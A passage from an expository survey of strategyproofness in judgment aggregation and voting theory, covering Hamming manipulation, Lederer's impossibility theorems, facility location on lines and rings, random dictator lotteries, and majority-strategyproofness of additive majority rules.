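If every member puts weight one half on tenure and one quarter on each premise, and the committee uses these weights too, overturning the vote against tenure counts twice as much as overturning the vote on one premise. The committee therefore repairs 110 by overturning a premise, say research, and adopts 100. Member 3 can no longer change the outcome by reporting 000. But member 1, who holds 111, can now gain by misreporting if she cares more about research than about teaching. If she reports 010, the majority becomes 010, and she gets her way on research but loses teaching.

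A committee that always repairs 110 by overturning the same issue is safe from manipulation only if no member cares more about that issue than about either of the others. If members disagree about which issue matters least, no fixed correction protects the committee against manipulation by all of them.

The lemmas do not cover the Kemeny rule, because its correction depends on the whole profile. On this agenda, however, the rule is also immune to Hamming manipulation when the number of voters is odd. A lie could help only a voter who holds 100 or 010, by moving the outcome from 111 to 000. That works only when the other ballots consist of $e+1$ votes for 111 and $e$ votes for 000, so the total number of voters must be even.

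Ranking three alternatives is safe for a different reason. The two infeasible vectors, 111 and 000, disagree on every issue, so all six rankings lie between them. Any correction to the nearest ranking is therefore immune to manipulation, whatever the weights on the issues, as long as the voters share those weights. A voter who weights the issues differently may still gain. If the ballots are $abc$, $bca$ and $cab$ and the rule returns $abc$, voter 3 can report $cba$ and get $bca$. She wins $c$ over $a$ and loses $a$ over $b$, which is a gain if she cares more about $c$ over $a$.

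The same argument covers an example Dokow and Falik take from machine learning, where a group labels data points as positive or negative and must choose from a fixed list of classifiers. Suppose the points are the four corners of a square and each classifier is a straight line with the positives on one side. Lines can produce 14 of the 16 possible labellings. The other two each make one diagonal pair positive and the other pair negative. These two labellings also disagree on every point, so the corrected majority is immune.

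When voters elect exactly $k$ of $m$ candidates, the rule that picks the $k$ candidates with the most votes and breaks ties by a fixed order is safe from manipulation. It is the Kemeny rule for that agenda. Two committees of size $k$ that share $s$ members are at distance $2(k-s)$, so minimising the total distance to the ballots means maximising the winners' total votes.

Suppose a voter's lie changes the committee. As many candidates enter as leave, so if her gains outnumber her losses, at least one candidate she opposes must leave and at least one she supports must enter. But the candidate she opposes was ahead of the one she supports even when she voted honestly, against the first and for the second. No other ballot could do more to reverse their order, so this exchange is impossible.

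She can still choose between two candidates she supports. Let the ballots be 1100, 1010 and 0110, with ties going to candidate 3, then 2, then 1. Candidates 3 and 2 win. If voter 1 reports 1001, candidate 2 drops to one vote and candidate 1 wins instead. She gains one issue and loses another, which helps her only if she prefers candidate 1 to candidate 2.

### Four alternatives

Four alternatives give six pairwise issues and 40 infeasible vectors, many of them close together. Dokow and Falik show that majority voting followed by a move to the nearest ranking fails in this case, using an example in which three judges rank $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$.

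| | $a$ over $b$ | $b$ over $c$ | $c$ over $a$ | $a$ over $d$ | $b$ over $d$ | $c$ over $d$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1: $abdc$ | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Judge 2: $bcad$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Judge 3: $dcab$ | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Majority | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Outcome: $abdc$ | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Judge 2 reports $bcda$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| New majority | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
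| New outcome: $bdca$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The honest outcome differs from judge 2's true ranking on three pairs, and the new outcome differs from it on two. She gains $b$ over $a$ and $c$ over $a$ but loses $a$ over $d$, so this is a Hamming manipulation but not a full one.

The lemmas explain why the manipulation works. When everyone votes honestly, the majority comparisons contain two cycles, one on $a$, $b$, $c$ and one on $a$, $c$, $d$. The rule reverses "$c$ over $a$", the comparison they share, which breaks both. If judge 2 reverses her vote on $a$ and $d$, she removes the cycle on $a$, $c$, $d$ and creates one on $a$, $b$, $d$. The two cycles now share "$a$ over $b$", so the rule reverses that instead. She cannot win either comparison by voting on it, but her vote on $a$ and $d$ determines which one the rule reverses.

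Every majority in the example is two to one, so the Kemeny rule returns the same two rankings and a voter can manipulate it with the same lie. Adding pairs of voters with opposite rankings doesn't change the margins, so the example extends to any larger odd number of voters. Adding more alternatives in the same order at the bottom of every ballot extends it to larger agendas.

A voter can gain from an even smaller lie. Lederer gives an example of five voters with the rankings $abcd$, $cdab$, $dbac$, $bcda$ and $adcb$, for which the Kemeny rule returns $dabc$. If voter 4 swaps her top two alternatives and reports $cbda$, the outcome becomes $cdab$, and its distance from her true ranking falls from four to three.

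Dokow and Falik left open how many alternatives it takes before every anonymous rule of a broader kind fails. These rules follow some independent and monotone method whenever its result is feasible, and may correct the result in any way when it is not.

### Lederer's impossibility theorems

Lederer shows that, for rankings, correcting the majority more cleverly does not avoid the problem in the example. A rule is *majority-consistent* if it returns the majority's verdicts whenever they form a ranking. No majority-consistent rule is immune to Hamming manipulation when there are at least four alternatives and enough voters.

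The proof starts with nine voters, with ballots $cdba$, $badc$, $dbac$, $cbad$, $adcb$, $cadb$, $dcba$, $dabc$ and $abcd$. Their majority preferences form a cycle, with $a$ preferred to $d$, $d$ to $c$, $c$ to $b$ and $b$ to $a$. If any one of the first four voters swapped $a$ and $b$, the majority preferences would form the ranking $adcb$, and the rule would have to return it. An immune rule must therefore give each of these four an outcome at least as near to her ballot as $adcb$ is. Voter 5 could make the majority ranking $dbac$ by reporting $dabc$, so the outcome must also be at least as near to her ballot as $dbac$ is. Only $adcb$ meets all five conditions.

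Now suppose voter 3, who believes $dbac$, reports $dbca$ instead. By a similar argument, the rule must return $dcba$, which is at distance two from her true ranking. Since $adcb$ is at distance three, she gains by lying.

Adding opposite pairs of voters and doubling the electorate extends this to every number of voters above nine except 10, 12, 14 and 16. For exactly four alternatives, a computer proof covers any number of voters from three upward.

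Lederer's main theorem drops majority-consistency and asks only for *unanimity*, meaning that the group ranks $x$ above $y$ whenever every voter does. No anonymous and unanimous rule is immune to Hamming manipulation if there are

- at least five alternatives and an even number of voters, or
- four alternatives and a number of voters divisible by four.

A computer established the two smallest cases, five alternatives with two voters and four alternatives with four voters. For a fixed size, there are finitely many profiles and finitely many possible outcomes for each, so a logical formula can express the claim that a suitable rule exists. The formula has one variable for each pair of a profile and a ranking, which is true if the rule returns that ranking for that profile. Some conditions require exactly one outcome per profile, and others forbid any pair of outcomes that would let a voter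 gain by lying. Anonymity and unanimity need no conditions of their own, because the formula treats profiles that differ only in who cast which ballot as one and omits outcomes that violate unanimity.

For two voters and five alternatives, the formula has 227,880 variables and about 59 million conditions. A SAT solver, which searches for a way to make such a formula true, proved both formulas unsatisfiable in less than a minute.

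Two arguments extend the result to larger cases. If a suitable rule existed for more alternatives, it would also work for fewer, with the extra ones placed at the bottom of every ballot in a fixed order. Unanimity keeps them there in the outcome, so the distances between rankings don't change. If a suitable rule existed for a multiple of the number of voters, the smaller group could use it by copying each ballot. If the copies of one voter's true ballot are then replaced with a false one, one at a time, no single replacement brings the outcome nearer to her true ranking, so replacing them all doesn't either.

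A human can hardly check the computer's reasoning. Even the case with two voters takes more than 20 pages, about 200 profiles and over 3,000 applications of immunity. Manuel Eberl therefore verified the theorem, including the small cases and the two extension arguments, in Isabelle, a proof assistant that checks every deduction from the axioms onward.

| Alternatives | Voters | Anonymous and unanimous rules immune to Hamming manipulation |
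|---|---|---|
| 3 | any number | exist, for example the Kemeny rule with suitable tie-breaking |
| 4 | 3 or 5 | exist |
| 4 | divisible by 4 | impossible |
| 4 | other numbers above 1 | not settled by the theorem |
| 5 or more | even | impossible |
| 5 or more | odd, at least 3 | not settled by the theorem |

The rules for three and five voters come from the solver, and they show that the theorem does not extend to all odd numbers of voters. With five or more alternatives, though, Lederer shows that for odd numbers of voters no anonymous rule can be immune and also follow every vote in which at most one person dissents. If one did, fixing one voter's ballot would leave an anonymous, unanimous and immune rule for an even number of voters, which the theorem rules out. With 101 voters, an anonymous and immune rule must therefore sometimes overrule a majority of 100 to one.

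Taken literally, Dokow and Falik's question has an uninteresting answer, because a rule that always returns $abcd$ is anonymous, immune and the result of an independent and monotone method, and a constant rule works for any number of alternatives. The question needs a condition that makes the rule respond to the votes. If the method is majority voting, the answer is four alternatives for every electorate of at least three. If the rule only has to be unanimous, the answer is four when the number of voters is divisible by four, either four or five for other even numbers, and still open for odd numbers. The solver's rules for three and five voters cannot be corrections of majority voting, but they might be corrections of some other method.

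The theorem fails without anonymity. Athanasoglou and colleagues constructed rules that are unanimous, not dictatorial and immune to Hamming manipulation, and that treat all alternatives alike. These rules favour some voters over others, as the near-dictatorial rule does.

The theorem also depends on counting all pairs equally. At the opposite extreme, where only the group's top alternative matters, the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem gives another negative result. Lederer leaves open whether some weighting in between allows attractive rules.

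### How much a lie can gain

A rule that is open to manipulation might still be acceptable if lying gained voters little, since they have to find out how others will vote and work out a useful lie. To measure this, Lederer uses the *incentive ratio*. Let $u(x, z)$ be the number of pairs on which rankings $x$ and $z$ agree. The incentive ratio of a rule is the largest possible value of

$$\frac{u(x^i, w)}{u(x^i, z)},$$

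where $z$ is the outcome when voter $i$ reports her true ranking $x^i$ and $w$ is an outcome that she can obtain by lying. The maximum covers all profiles and all numbers of voters. An immune rule has a ratio of 1.

| Rule | 4 alternatives | 5 alternatives | 10 alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borda and other positional scoring rules | unbounded | unbounded | unbounded |
| Kemeny | 2 to 6 | 5 to 10 | 35 to 45 |
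| Squared Kemeny | 6 | 10 | 45 |
| Minimal Compromise | 2 | 3 | 8 |

Positional scoring rules give each alternative points for its place on each ballot. Under these rules, the ratio of the pairs a voter wins by lying to the pairs they win by voting honestly is unbounded, because a voter who disagrees with the outcome on every pair can sometimes win one by lying. The gain in such a case can be as small as one pair, but under rules like Borda, where every higher place earns more points, it can reach roughly a quarter of the square of the number of alternatives.

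Under the Kemeny rule, a voter who agrees with nothing in the outcome is powerless, because her honest ballot is as far from it as a ballot can be, but a voter who agrees with it on one pair may have great power. Lederer constructs profiles in which two almost opposite rankings tie for the smallest total distance from the ballots. The voter agrees with the winning ranking only on the order of two neighbours in her own ranking. Swapping them moves her ballot one step farther from the winner and one step closer to the other ranking, which breaks the tie. With ten alternatives, the outcome then agrees with her on 35 of the 45 pairs instead of 1.

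The squared Kemeny rule minimises the sum of squared distances, so it gives more weight to voters who are far from the outcome. It is more open to manipulation than the Kemeny rule. Its ratio is already 3 with three alternatives, a case in which the Kemeny rule is immune to manipulation.

The *Minimal Compromise rule* orders the alternatives by the worst place that any voter gives them, and its ratio with $m \ge 4$ alternatives is $m-2$. Lederer proves that no unanimous rule that scores alternatives by how often they appear in each place has a lower ratio. Voters gain little by lying under the Minimal Compromise rule partly because their votes have little effect on the result. One voter who ranks an alternative last puts it in the bottom group, even if everyone else ranks it first. In a large electorate, every alternative is likely to be somebody's last choice, and then the tie-breaking order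 alone determines the result.

The rule looks better when a few people rank many alternatives, as hiring committees do. Lederer points out that some rules then guarantee every voter a fair share of agreement, which caps the ratio. With $n$ voters and $m$ alternatives, the *Proportional Sequential Borda rule* ensures that each voter agrees with the outcome on at least $\binom{m}{2}/n$ pairs, rounded down. If five people rank 30 applicants, each gets at least 87 of the 435 pairs, so lying can't increase anyone's agreement more than fivefold.

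These are worst cases. They give no indication of how often a voter has such an opportunity, or of whether she could recognise it.

### Sites on a street and on a ring road

Agendas with a simple geometry show how much more choice of rules Hamming preferences allow than the strictest test does. In *Mechanism Design on Discrete Lines and Cycles*, Dokow, Feldman and colleagues (2012) study how a town can choose a site for a facility when residents report where they live and each wants it as near as possible.

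On a street, the sites correspond to the judgments on the tax agenda. Site 2 becomes "at least 1%, at least 2%, not at least 3%", and the number of steps between two sites is the Hamming distance. The median site is already immune to partial manipulation. Dokow and colleagues determine which other rules are immune for residents who care only about distance, assuming that every site can win. They are the rules that meet these conditions:

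- when a resident moves in one direction, the outcome never moves in the other;
- her move changes the outcome only if the stretch she covers comes within one step of it;
- if the outcome changes, the stretch it covers and the stretch she covers share at least two neighbouring sites.

The slack of one step allows some new rules. Suppose two council members choose a tax of 0, 1 or 2%. The council adopts 2% if either wants it, 1% if both want 1%, and 0 otherwise. A member who wants 1% and has a colleague who wants 0 gets 0. If she claims to want 2%, she gets 2%, which is just as far from the 1% she wants. The lie is a partial manipulation because it wins her the 1% threshold, but it also loses her the 2% threshold, so it doesn't help someone who counts thresholds. *Strategyproof Facility Location Mechanisms on Discrete Trees* (2021) extends the characterisation from streets to networks that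 branch but contain no loops.

On a ring road, the possible rules depend on the number of sites. With six sites, the strictest test allows only a dictator, but Hamming preferences allow an anonymous rule, since the six sites correspond to the rankings of three alternatives. With three residents and up to seven sites, the town can choose the home of the resident opposite the widest gap between neighbouring residents, breaking ties in a fixed way.

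Larger rings force what Dokow and colleagues call a *1-dictator*, a voter from whom the outcome is never more than one step away.

| Sites on the ring | Two voters | Three voters | Four or more voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| up to 12 | anonymous rules exist | anonymous rules exist | rules without a 1-dictator exist |
| 13, 14 or 16 | always a 1-dictator | anonymous rules exist | rules without a 1-dictator exist |
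| 15, or 17 to 21 | always a 1-dictator | always a 1-dictator | always a 1-dictator |
| 22 or more | always a 1-dictator | always a 1-dictator | always a 1-dictator |

The table covers immune rules under which every site can win. The rules for four or more voters depend on only three of the voters, so they are not anonymous. An exhaustive computer search settled the rings of 15 and 17 to 21 sites for three voters.

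The proof for large rings uses two facts about immune rules. A resident who moves towards the facility cannot change its location. A resident who moves a step away either leaves it in place or makes it jump to the other side of her, at roughly the same distance. On a large ring without a 1-dictator, such jumps would have to occur at places that depend on where the other residents live. Dokow and colleagues construct profiles that two sequences of moves can reach, with the facility ending up in a different place each time.

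The other residents can have some influence even when there is a 1-dictator. On a ring with an even number of sites, the town can divide the sites into neighbouring pairs, let resident 1 choose the pair by reporting where she lives, and let the others choose between its two sites by majority vote. Resident 1 can't do better by choosing a pair other than her own, and every other resident is strictly closer to one of the two sites. The facility is always at resident 1's home or next to it.

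This can be bad for the town. If all the other residents live together at the opposite end of a large ring, the facility serves one person and everyone else travels halfway round. For rings of 22 or more sites, the total distance under any immune rule can be at least $\tfrac35 n$ times the smallest possible total, where $n$ is the number of residents. This factor approaches $n-1$ as the ring grows.

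Whether a 1-dictator is needed depends on the network's shape as well as its size. With two residents, a ring of 14 sites requires a 1-dictator, but adding a road between two opposite sites removes that requirement. The road creates two rings of eight sites each. If the residents live on different rings, the town chooses one end of the new road. If they live on the same ring, it uses a rule for a ring of eight sites.

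The ring result also applies to machine learning. Suppose $k$ data points lie on a line and a classifier labels everything on one side of a cut-off as positive. The $2k$ possible labellings form a ring. With 11 points or more, any immune rule that can return every classifier has a 1-dictator, an expert whose labels differ from the group's on at most one point. The total number of errors can therefore exceed the minimum by a factor proportional to the number of experts.

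### Drawing a voter at random

A lottery avoids these impossibilities. The group draws one voter at random, with equal chances, and adopts her judgment. This *random dictator* rule is anonymous, always returns a feasible judgment and follows every unanimous vote. It is also immune to manipulation by any voter who likes no outcome better than her own judgment, since her ballot matters only when it becomes the outcome. This holds even if she doesn't count issues or prefer closer outcomes to more distant ones.

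Its weakness is that it ignores how many people hold a view. If eight members of a tenure committee vote 000 and one votes 111, the candidate gets tenure one time in nine.

On average, though, the result is never very bad. Let $o$ be the feasible judgment with the smallest total distance $D$ to the voters' judgments. By the triangle inequality, the expected total distance under the lottery satisfies

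$$\frac1n \sum_{i \ne j} d(x^i, x^j) \;\le\; \frac1n \sum_{i \neq j} \bigl( d(x^i, o) + d(o, x^j) \bigr) \;=\; \Bigl(2 - \frac2n\Bigr) D.$$

The factor stays below 2 for any number of voters, but immune rules without a lottery can do worse by a factor close to $n-1$ on a large ring.

In classification, an expert's true judgment may be infeasible, because her labels may not fit any permitted classifier. Meir, Procaccia and Rosenschein (2009), in *Strategyproof Classification with Shared Inputs*, showed that variations of the random dictator still guarantee approximately optimal results for every class of classifiers, provided all experts label the same points. The group draws an expert at random and adopts the permitted classifier nearest to her labels. Replacing her labels with this classifier raises the factor to $3 - 2/n$, because the classifier can be as far from her labels as $o$ is.

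*Tight bounds for strategyproof classification* (2011) proves that no immune rule can guarantee a better factor than this in general. The proof shows that any immune rule in this setting must choose a dictator at random, with fixed probabilities. *Algorithms for strategyproof classification* (Meir, Procaccia and Rosenschein, 2012) points out that such results also apply to facility location and judgment aggregation.

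When every voter's own judgment is feasible, other lotteries can do better than the random dictator. For three voters on a ring, the random dictator's factor is $\tfrac43$. According to *Improved Approximation Ratio for Strategyproof Facility Location on a Cycle* (2025), Reshef Meir found a lottery immune to manipulation in 2019 with a factor of $\tfrac76$.

Randomness also helps with four alternatives, where every fixed correction of majority voting fails. Dokow and Falik mention an immune rule for this case that applies a monotone method to each pair of alternatives and then picks the nearest ranking, choosing at random if several are equally near.

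## Protection limited to votes with a consistent majority

Botan and Endriss (2020), in *Majority-Strategyproofness in Judgment Aggregation*, proved that a voter gains nothing by lying under the Slater and Kemeny rules if the majority is consistent either when she votes honestly or when she lies. The result assumes that the number of voters is odd and that she judges outcomes by the number of issues on which they match her own view. It doesn't rule out manipulation in the example of three judges ranking four alternatives, because the majority comparisons there contain a cycle both when judge 2 votes honestly and when she lies.

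### Lies that start or end at a consistent majority

Botan and Endriss call a rule *domain-strategyproof* for a set $D$ of profiles if no voter can gain by lying when $D$ contains the honest profile, the profile after the lie, or both. *Majority-strategyproofness* is the case where $D$ contains every profile whose issue-wise majority is feasible. Unless stated otherwise, a gain means a smaller Hamming distance, and the number of voters is odd.

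Suppose the rule is *majority-preserving*, meaning it returns the issue-wise majority whenever that is feasible. One half of the condition ensures that if the honest votes have a consistent majority, no voter gains by lying. The other half ensures that if the submitted ballots have a consistent majority, no voter has profited from a lie, because an honest ballot would have served her at least as well given the ballots the others cast. Botan and Endriss present this second guarantee as a check a group can run after the vote. The check considers voters one at a time, so it does not rule out several of them having lied together.

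A group could instead refuse any combination of ballots outside $D$, for example any that lacks the left-to-right alignment that guarantees a consistent majority. Botan (2021), in *Strategyproof Social Choice for Restricted Domains*, objects that such a ban forces somebody to misreport if the honest profile lies outside $D$. Under domain-strategyproofness, voters may submit any feasible judgment.

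### Additive majority rules

The theorem covers a family of rules that Nehring and Pivato (2019), in *Majority rule in the absence of a majority*, introduced to develop the idea that smaller supermajorities should yield to larger ones. An *additive majority rule* has a gain function $g$, which gives the value of adopting an answer that $k$ voters support. The rule picks the feasible judgment $x$ with the largest total

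$$\sum_{j=1}^m g(\text{number of votes for } x_j \text{ on issue } j).$$

The function must never decrease, and it must give any answer with a majority a higher value than any answer without one, so every such rule is majority-preserving.

| Rule | $g(k)$ | Which majorities it overturns |
|---|---|---|
| Slater | 1 if $k > n/2$, otherwise 0 | as few as possible |
| Kemeny | $k$ | those with the smallest total margin |
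| Leximax | $(2m)^k$ | never a larger one to save any number of smaller ones |

Nehring and Pivato's definition excludes the Slater rule, and Botan and Endriss widened the definition slightly. Many other gain functions are possible. With $g(k) = 1 + \frac12 + \dots + \frac1k$, for example, larger majorities count for more, but each extra vote adds less than the one before.

In the earlier example, five voters support different packages and all reject an eleventh measure. The Slater and Kemeny rules adopt that measure, but *leximax* adopts one of the packages, because under leximax no number of four-to-one majorities outweighs a unanimous vote.

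### Why the lie does not pay

As in the previous section, let $v$ be the majority if voter $i$ is honest and $u$ the majority if she lies. Because $v$ lies between her true judgment $x^i$ and $u$, the distances add up:

$$d(x^i, u) = d(x^i, v) + d(v, u).$$

Overturning a majority of $k$ votes adds $g(k) - g(n-k)$ to the group's penalty, and this increase is smallest when the majority won by a single vote. The majorities $v$ and $u$ differ only on issues that the liar swung alone, which she can do only if a single vote decides the issue. Moving from $v$ to $u$ therefore overturns $d(v,u)$ majorities with the smallest possible penalty for each. Overturning more majorities than that would add a larger penalty.

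Now suppose that $v$ is infeasible and $u$ is feasible. The lie then produces $u$. The honest outcome $z$ costs no more than $u$ does, so it overturns at most $d(v,u)$ majorities. By the triangle inequality,

$$d(x^i, z) \le d(x^i, v) + d(v, z) \le d(x^i, v) + d(v, u) = d(x^i, u).$$

The honest outcome is at least as near to her judgment as the dishonest one. If instead $v$ is feasible and $u$ is not, the same comparison of costs shows that the dishonest outcome $w$ satisfies $d(u,w) \le d(u,v)$. Hence

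$$d(x^i, w) \ge d(x^i, u) - d(u, w) \ge d(x^i, u) - d(u, v) = d(x^i, v),$$

and $v$ is what she gets by being honest. If both majorities are feasible, the rule is majority voting at both profiles, which is immune.

These inequalities hold for every outcome that ties for the best total, so the group may break such ties in any way. The committee that filled its vacancies by two conflicting customs was open to manipulation only because both majorities were infeasible. The number of voters must be odd because ties on single issues can allow manipulation. Suppose a committee of two uses the Kemeny rule on the tenure agenda and breaks ties in favour of 000, then 111, then 100. If the ballots are 111 and 100, the outcome is 111. If the second member reports 000 instead, every feasible judgment ties and the outcome is 000, which is nearer to her true judgment.

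Botan and Endriss illustrate the problem by adding a fourth issue to teaching, research and tenure: whether the first two have the same answer. The feasible set is $\{1111, 1000, 0100, 0001\}$. If the ballots are 1111, 1000 and 0100, the majority is 1100, which is not feasible. Premise-based voting returns 1111, which differs from member 2's ballot, 1000, on three issues. If she reports 0100 instead, the majority and the outcome are both 0100, which differs from 1000 on only two. She cannot gain this way under the Slater and Kemeny rules, because they already return 1000 or 0100 at the honest ballots.

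For the Slater rule, the theorem also follows from a lemma by Dokow and Falik. By that lemma, a Hamming manipulation is possible only if the majority judgments before and after it are both infeasible and no feasible judgment lies between them.

Comparing costs extends this lemma to every additive majority rule. If a feasible $t$ lies between $v$ and $u$, moving from either one to $t$ overturns only majorities of one vote. The outcomes therefore satisfy $d(v,z) \le d(v,t)$ and $d(u,w) \le d(u,t)$, which is all the lemma's proof requires. So leximax, like the Slater and Kemeny rules, is immune to Hamming manipulation when there are three alternatives and an odd number of voters.

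### Following the majority is not enough

Premise-based voting on the four-issue agenda is majority-preserving and still fails. Botan and Endriss mention a simpler rule that also fails. It returns the majority judgment if that judgment is consistent and a fixed judgment otherwise. Groups that keep the status quo when they cannot reach a coherent decision use a rule like this. On the tenure agenda, let the fixed judgment be 000.

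| Ballots | Majority | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 111, 100, 000 | 100 | 100 |
| 111, 100, 010 | 110 | 000 |
| 100, 100, 010 | 100 | 100 |

If the ballots in the top row are honest, Member 3 can report 010, which makes the majority inconsistent and changes the outcome to 000, exactly her own judgment. This is a full manipulation. If the ballots in the middle row are honest, Member 1, who holds 111, can report 100, which produces a consistent majority and reduces her distance from the outcome from three to two.

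The *Dodgson rule* changes as few individual answers as possible, while keeping every ballot feasible, until the majority is consistent, and then returns that majority. Botan and Endriss show that a voter can benefit from a lie that makes the majority consistent. Suppose the only feasible judgments are 000100, 001011 and 111111, and each has one supporter. The smallest changes that make the majority consistent replace 111111 with 001011 or the reverse, so those two judgments tie. The first voter disagrees with 001011 on four issues and with 111111 on five, so she prefers 001011. If she reports 001011 herself, it has a majority and is the only outcome.

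They also claim that a voter can gain by disturbing a consistent majority. Their example contains an error, and correcting it leaves the lying voter no better off, but the claim is true. One example uses seven proposals, with 1100000, 0011100, 0000000, 1110011 and 1110000 as the feasible judgments.

| | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 | Majority | Dodgson outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 1100000 | 0011100 | 0000000 | 0000000 | 0000000 |
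| Voter 1 lies | 1110011 | 0011100 | 0000000 | 0010000 | 1110000 |

After the lie, the smallest repair changes voter 3's ballot to 1100000, which takes two changes and makes the majority 1110000. Every other repair takes at least three. Voter 1 now disagrees with the outcome on one proposal instead of two. The number of changes a repair needs under this rule depends on which ballots are feasible, so overturning even a one-vote majority can take many changes, and the comparison of repair sizes fails.

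### Rules that return several outcomes

Some rules return a set of tied outcomes without choosing among them. The *Maximal Condorcet rule* returns a feasible judgment if no other feasible judgment keeps the same majority answers and at least one more. On the original tenure ballots it returns 111, 100 and 010.

The *Ranked Agenda rule* resembles a fixed-order majority rule, except that the votes set the order. It considers answers in order of majority size, largest first, and accepts each one that is consistent with those already accepted. When majorities are equally large, it tries every order and returns all the results. *A partial taxonomy of judgment aggregation rules, and their properties* (2015) describes leximax as a refinement of this rule, since every result of leximax is also a result of the Ranked Agenda rule.

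Whether a voter gains by lying then depends on how she compares sets of judgments. Suppose a committee votes on teaching, research, tenure and a bonus. Tenure requires good teaching and good research. The bonus requires good teaching and good supervision, but the committee does not vote on supervision. The ballots are 1111, 1001 and 0100, so the majority is 1101. Both rules return all three ballots, at distances 0, 2 and 3 from member 1's judgment. If she reports 1001 instead of 1111, they return only 1001, at distance 2.

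- An *optimistic* voter compares the best outcomes in the two sets. Member 1 would stay honest, because 1111 is still possible.
- A *pessimistic* voter compares the worst outcomes. She would lie to get rid of 0100.
- A *cautious* voter, in the strictest sense, prefers one set to another only if everything in it is at least as good as everything in the other. She cannot compare these two sets, so she has no reason to lie.

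Optimistic voters may also manipulate in the opposite direction, turning a consistent majority into an inconsistent one. Suppose a firm votes, in this order, on launching a product, a laboratory test, a field trial, insurance, and a policy that launching without insurance requires both the test and the trial. The ballots are 11111, 10011 and 00001. The majority, 10011, is feasible but disagrees with voter 1 about the test and the trial. If she reports 11101, the majority becomes 10001, which violates the policy by launching the product without insurance, a test or a trial. The possible outcomes under both rules now include 11101, which differs from her judgment only on insurance. An optimist would misreport for this outcome, although 00001 is also possible.

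Botan and Endriss prove that, under both rules, pessimists cannot profitably disturb a consistent majority and optimists cannot profitably create one. The proof uses the fact that the Maximal Condorcet rule always includes the Slater outcomes and the Ranked Agenda rule always includes the leximax outcomes, both of which come from additive majority rules. A pessimist who disturbs a consistent majority needs every new outcome to be better than the old one, but the new set includes an additive majority rule's outcome, which is no better. An optimist who creates a consistent majority needs it to be better than every outcome of voting honestly, but at least one of those is as good or better. Strictly cautious voters cannot profit from either manipulation, so both rules are majority-strategyproof for them.

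That protection is fragile, because a committee eventually has to settle on one judgment. If everyone knows that it breaks ties in favour of 0100, member 1 can tell that honesty leads to 0100 and that reporting 1001 leads to 1001, so she gains by lying however cautious she is.

Additive majority rules don't have this weakness. Botan shows that they are majority-strategyproof for every way of comparing sets of outcomes that meets a minimal condition: a voter who prefers one set to another must prefer some outcome in the first to some outcome in the second. The proof above shows that no outcome of lying is better for the voter than any outcome of honesty, so under this condition the voter can't prefer the set that results from lying.

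### When both majorities are inconsistent

Majority-strategyproofness does not rule out lies that change one infeasible majority into another. For example, Judge 2's lie works against every additive majority rule, because all the majorities are two to one.

For rankings of four or more alternatives, a majority-preserving rule that blocks lies ending at a consistent majority must be open to some lie elsewhere. Lederer's proof with nine voters uses only lies that end at a consistent majority to fix the two outcomes. Any majority-preserving rule that blocks those lies is therefore open to voter 3's lie, which leads from one cyclic majority to another.

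How useful the guarantee is depends on how often majorities are consistent. Under an additive majority rule, Hamming manipulation is possible only in profiles with an infeasible majority, so the rate of infeasible majorities is an upper limit on the rate of manipulable profiles. For long rankings this limit is nearly useless. If the members of a large group rank 30 applicants at random, each of ten separate triples of applicants produces a cycle with probability 8.8%, independently of the others. At least 60% of profiles therefore have an inconsistent majority, even before counting cycles that involve applicants from different triples.

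### When voters care about some issues more than others

The theorem also assumes that voters weigh all issues equally. Botan proves that for every additive majority rule there are closeness-respecting preferences under which a voter gains by lying, even when the lie produces a consistent majority. In the example, the three feasible judgments are 11000, 01011 and 10111, with one supporter each. The majority is 11011, and every additive majority rule returns 01011. If voter 1 reports 10111, that judgment becomes the majority and wins. It agrees with her true judgment only on the first issue, while 01011 agrees with it on the second and third. She therefore gains if she cares more about the first issue than about the second and third together.

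Member 3's lie under premise-based voting in the tenure case is of the same kind. It changes the ballots to 111, 100 and 000, which have a consistent majority, 100. The result would therefore pass the check after the vote, even though she may have lied to block tenure.

A committee whose members share the same known weights can fix this by multiplying the gain on each issue by that issue's weight. The proof then works with weighted distances, because overturning a one-vote majority still loses the least per unit of weight. If members have different weights, no single set of multipliers works for everyone, and a consistent majority no longer guarantees that nobody benefited from lying.

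## Limited information, hard computation and groups of voters

Nearly every manipulation so far involves a voter who knows the other ballots, can find the false ballot that helps her, and acts alone. Some manipulable rules become safe when voters know less about each other's ballots, but cooperation among voters makes some otherwise safe rules manipulable.

### Voters who don't know the other ballots

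In *Strategyproof judgment aggregation under partial information*, Terzopoulou and Endriss (2019) represent a voter's information as a list of the combinations of ballots that, as far as she knows, the others might submit. With full information the list has one entry, and with no information it contains every combination. She lies only if the false ballot gives her a better outcome for at least one combination on the list and a worse outcome for none.

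In their example, five professors decide on tenure by premise-based voting, with majority votes on research, teaching and service. Tenure requires all three.

| | Research | Teaching | Service | Tenure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Bob | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Carol | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Deniz | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Enrique | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Yes votes | 3 | 3 | 4 | |

The committee grants tenure, which Alice opposes. If she knows the other ballots, she can block it by denying that the research is good. Denying that the service is good would not block it, because three yes votes would remain. If she is unsure only of Enrique's view on service, denying that the research is good still blocks tenure, whichever view he holds.

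If she doesn't know the votes on research and teaching either, she can't rule out that all the others voted no on teaching. In that case tenure fails anyway, and voting no on research could prevent a finding she agrees with. Whether that risk deters her depends on how much she cares about the findings.

Withholding information never makes a rule less safe. A lie tempts a voter only if it helps her for some combination of the others' judgments that she considers possible and hurts her for none. If that combination were the true one, a better-informed voter would consider fewer combinations possible but would still include it, so the same lie would tempt her too. Independent and monotone rules are safe under full information, so they are safe whatever voters know.

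### Plurality without polls

Voters can manipulate the plurality rule when they know the other ballots. Terzopoulou and Endriss prove that they cannot when they know nothing about those ballots, for any agenda and all closeness-respecting preferences, provided there are at least seven voters.

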